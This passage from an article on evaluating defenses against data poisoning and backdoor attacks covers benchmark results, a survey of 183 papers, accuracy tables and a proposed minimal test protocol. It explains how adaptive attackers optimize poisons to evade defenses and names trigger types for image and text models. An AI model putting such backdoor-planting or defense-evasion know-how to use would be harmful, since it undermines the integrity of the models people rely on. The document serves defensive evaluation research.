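| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 2% |

The clean-label patch attack shows no change in the last column because its original setting already used an unfamiliar network. Feature collision also failed when the only change was a horizontal flip of the target image, succeeding only 7% of the time.

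The poison rate was a poor measure of the attacker's strength. At a 1% poison rate, Convex Polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Between the same two settings, the clean-label patch attack's success rate rose from 6% to 92%. Two papers that both report a 1% poison rate may therefore describe very different threats.

Attackers have since addressed some of these weaknesses, for instance by applying random crops and flips while optimizing the poisons. The benchmark is also limited by small samples. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%), compared with 8 of 25 (32%) for gradient matching.

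### What researchers usually test

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers that appeared at nine leading AI and security conferences or were widely used for comparison. About a third of the defenses act during training, and nearly 60% act on the finished model. Most papers use three data sets, one to three types of network and at most five attacks. CIFAR-10 is the most common data set and ResNet the most common type of network. Only about 20% of the papers use the full ImageNet data set. The most common attacks are BadNets and blended pictures, both from 2017, and the most common poison rates are 1% and 5%. Only about 5% of the papers report how long the defense takes to run.

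About 58% of the defenses faced some form of adaptive attacker, 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. This count is a better guide than the "almost never" in the paper's introduction, but it doesn't measure how hard the attackers tried.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks, four networks and poison rates from 0% to 20%. Two of the defenses they tested change how the model trains. Anti-backdoor learning unlearns low-loss examples, and CBD trains a second model to differ from one that has learned the backdoor. The table shows the average clean accuracy with these two defenses. Without an attack or a defense, the networks averaged about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

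| Defense and data | No poisons | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning, CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 53.1% | 17.9% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, ImageNet | 69.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CBD, CIFAR-100 | 44.1% | 48.0% | 59.9% | 46.4% | 40.6% |
| CBD, ImageNet | 31.2% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 30.5% | 30.0% |

On ImageNet with 1% of the data poisoned, anti-backdoor learning had an attack success rate of 0%, but the model's clean accuracy was no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The attack success rate alone would make this look like a perfect defense, yet fewer than half of the papers in the review report clean accuracy.

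Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the data before training, was the only defense that worked on ImageNet. It kept attack success at about 1% or less and accuracy between 66% and 80%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 9% to 13%. Trap and Replace, which acts during training, lowered attack success to about 7% on one CIFAR-100 network but only to 51% on another.

These experiments probably make some defenses look worse than they are. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, which its developers had often chosen for smaller data sets, and acknowledge that tuning might have helped. But defenders with a new data set would also start with settings chosen for other data, and they can't tune those settings against an attack they haven't detected.

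Some of the attacks were weak even without a defense. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, succeeded less than 2% of the time against undefended models on ImageNet, because even poisoning an entire class changes only about 0.1% of the data. A low attack success rate against a defended model means little unless the paper also reports the rate for an undefended one, and many papers don't.

### How a defense can look better than it is

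An attack made for an undefended model may fail against almost any change to training, so Geiping and colleagues retrained the attacker's surrogate with their own defense. A useful control is a change that lowers clean accuracy as much as the defense does but has no particular connection to poisoning. If the control also stops the attack, as random noise did in tests by Liu and colleagues, the attack is too weak to show that the defense adds anything.

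An attacker can optimize poisons against a defense that measures how unusual each example is, as Koh and colleagues showed for loss filters. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) retested TRIM, Huber regression and Sever against poisons that balance damage against detectability. When the attacker prioritized avoiding detection, most of the defenses left the model with a larger error than no defense.

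A defender who knows the true poison rate has another unrealistic advantage. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of 50,000 images. A perfect filter that is given the true rate removes exactly those 500. A defender who guesses 0.5% leaves at least 250 poisons in the data, and one who guesses 5% discards at least 2,000 clean images. TRIM needs the true rate. Geiping and colleagues gave it only to competing filters, so it didn't improve the results of their own method.

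Tuning is harder to spot in a published result. With availability poisoning, a defender who has clean validation data can see accuracy fall and adjust the training. A backdoor or a targeted attack causes no such drop, so researchers who use attack success to choose the number of epochs, the LoRA rank or the loss threshold are relying on a measurement that only the attacker can make.

Small samples make this worse. Suppose researchers try ten settings, each of which really lets 10% of attacks through, and run 20 trials with each. The chance that at least one setting shows no successes is

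$$1-\big(1-0.9^{20}\big)^{10}\approx 73\%$$

Suppose researchers test several settings of a defense and choose one that stopped every attack in the test, although it would fail against one attack in ten on average. If they report that test result, they will claim a 0% attack success rate when the true rate is 10%. Testing the chosen setting again on new attacks would correct the error.

Defenders can tune without seeing the real attack by planting their own backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum chose settings on a known trigger and then kept them fixed. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) suggests tuning against BadNets to prepare for an unknown attack, and found that changing the settings had similar effects on three kinds of backdoor. That defense prunes a finished model, so the result may not hold for defenses that change the training objective. In Zhu and colleagues'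 tests on language models, for example, the limit had to be stricter for some triggers than for others.

The undefended model needs to be tuned as carefully as the defended one. According to *Mithridates* (2023), ordinary settings such as the learning rate and batch size affect how easily a model learns a backdoor, and settings that resist backdoors can reduce accuracy on the main task. If the defended model also has a lower learning rate than the undefended one, some of the protection may come from the learning rate.

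### A minimal test protocol

*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) already called for adaptive attacks and a broad range of triggers. For a defense that changes the training objective, a minimal test would look like this:

1. **Settings.** The researchers tune the defense on a backdoor they plant themselves, then keep every setting fixed. They give the undefended model and competing defenses the same amount of tuning.
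2. **Attacker.** The attacker knows the defense and trains several surrogates with it. The attacker also tries optimizing the poisons through the defense, exceeding the perturbation budget it was built for, and ignoring it altogether. The researchers report the most successful version. If ignoring the defense works best, the adaptive optimization has probably failed, and its low success rate is not evidence of safety.
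3. **Poison rate.** The defender doesn't know it. The researchers test the same settings with no poisons, with a few tenths of a percent and with 1%, 5% and 10%, and also report the number of poisons and the size of the data set.
4. **Triggers.** For images, the tests include a small patch, a pattern over the whole image, an attack with cover samples, and a gradient-matching attack that never puts the trigger in the training data. For text, they include a rare word, an ordinary sentence and a writing style. The researchers report the worst result as well as the average.
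5. **Accuracy.** The researchers report clean accuracy overall and for the rarest groups, with and without poisons. They also give the number of test images in each group, because accuracy measured on 50 images has a standard error of up to seven points.
6. **Cost.** The researchers report training time and memory relative to ordinary training on the same hardware, including the time spent on tuning.
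7. **Trials.** For targeted attacks, the researchers report the number of successes and attempts with an exact or Wilson interval. For backdoors, they repeat the whole training run and report how much the results vary.

Results should report accuracy and attack success separately. Lukas and Kerschbaum measure a defense's effectiveness as clean accuracy minus attack success rate, though they recommend looking at the whole trade-off. In the ImageNet tests by Abad and colleagues, undefended models under the BadNets attack averaged 71% accuracy and 81% attack success, which gives a score of about −10. A defense that made the model useless and scored zero would therefore count as an improvement.

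Even this minimum takes a long time to run for slow defenses. Adversarial poisoning training takes a little over four hours per CIFAR-10 model on one graphics card. If no attack succeeds, 59 victim models are enough to support a claim that the attack success rate is below 5%, and training them would take about 10 days. Supporting a claim of below 1% would take about 53 days. Both figures cover one attack at one poison rate and exclude the time to train the attacker's surrogate models. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results so that researchers don't have to rerun old defenses. That would save some of this work, but someone would still have to design an adaptive attack for each new defense.
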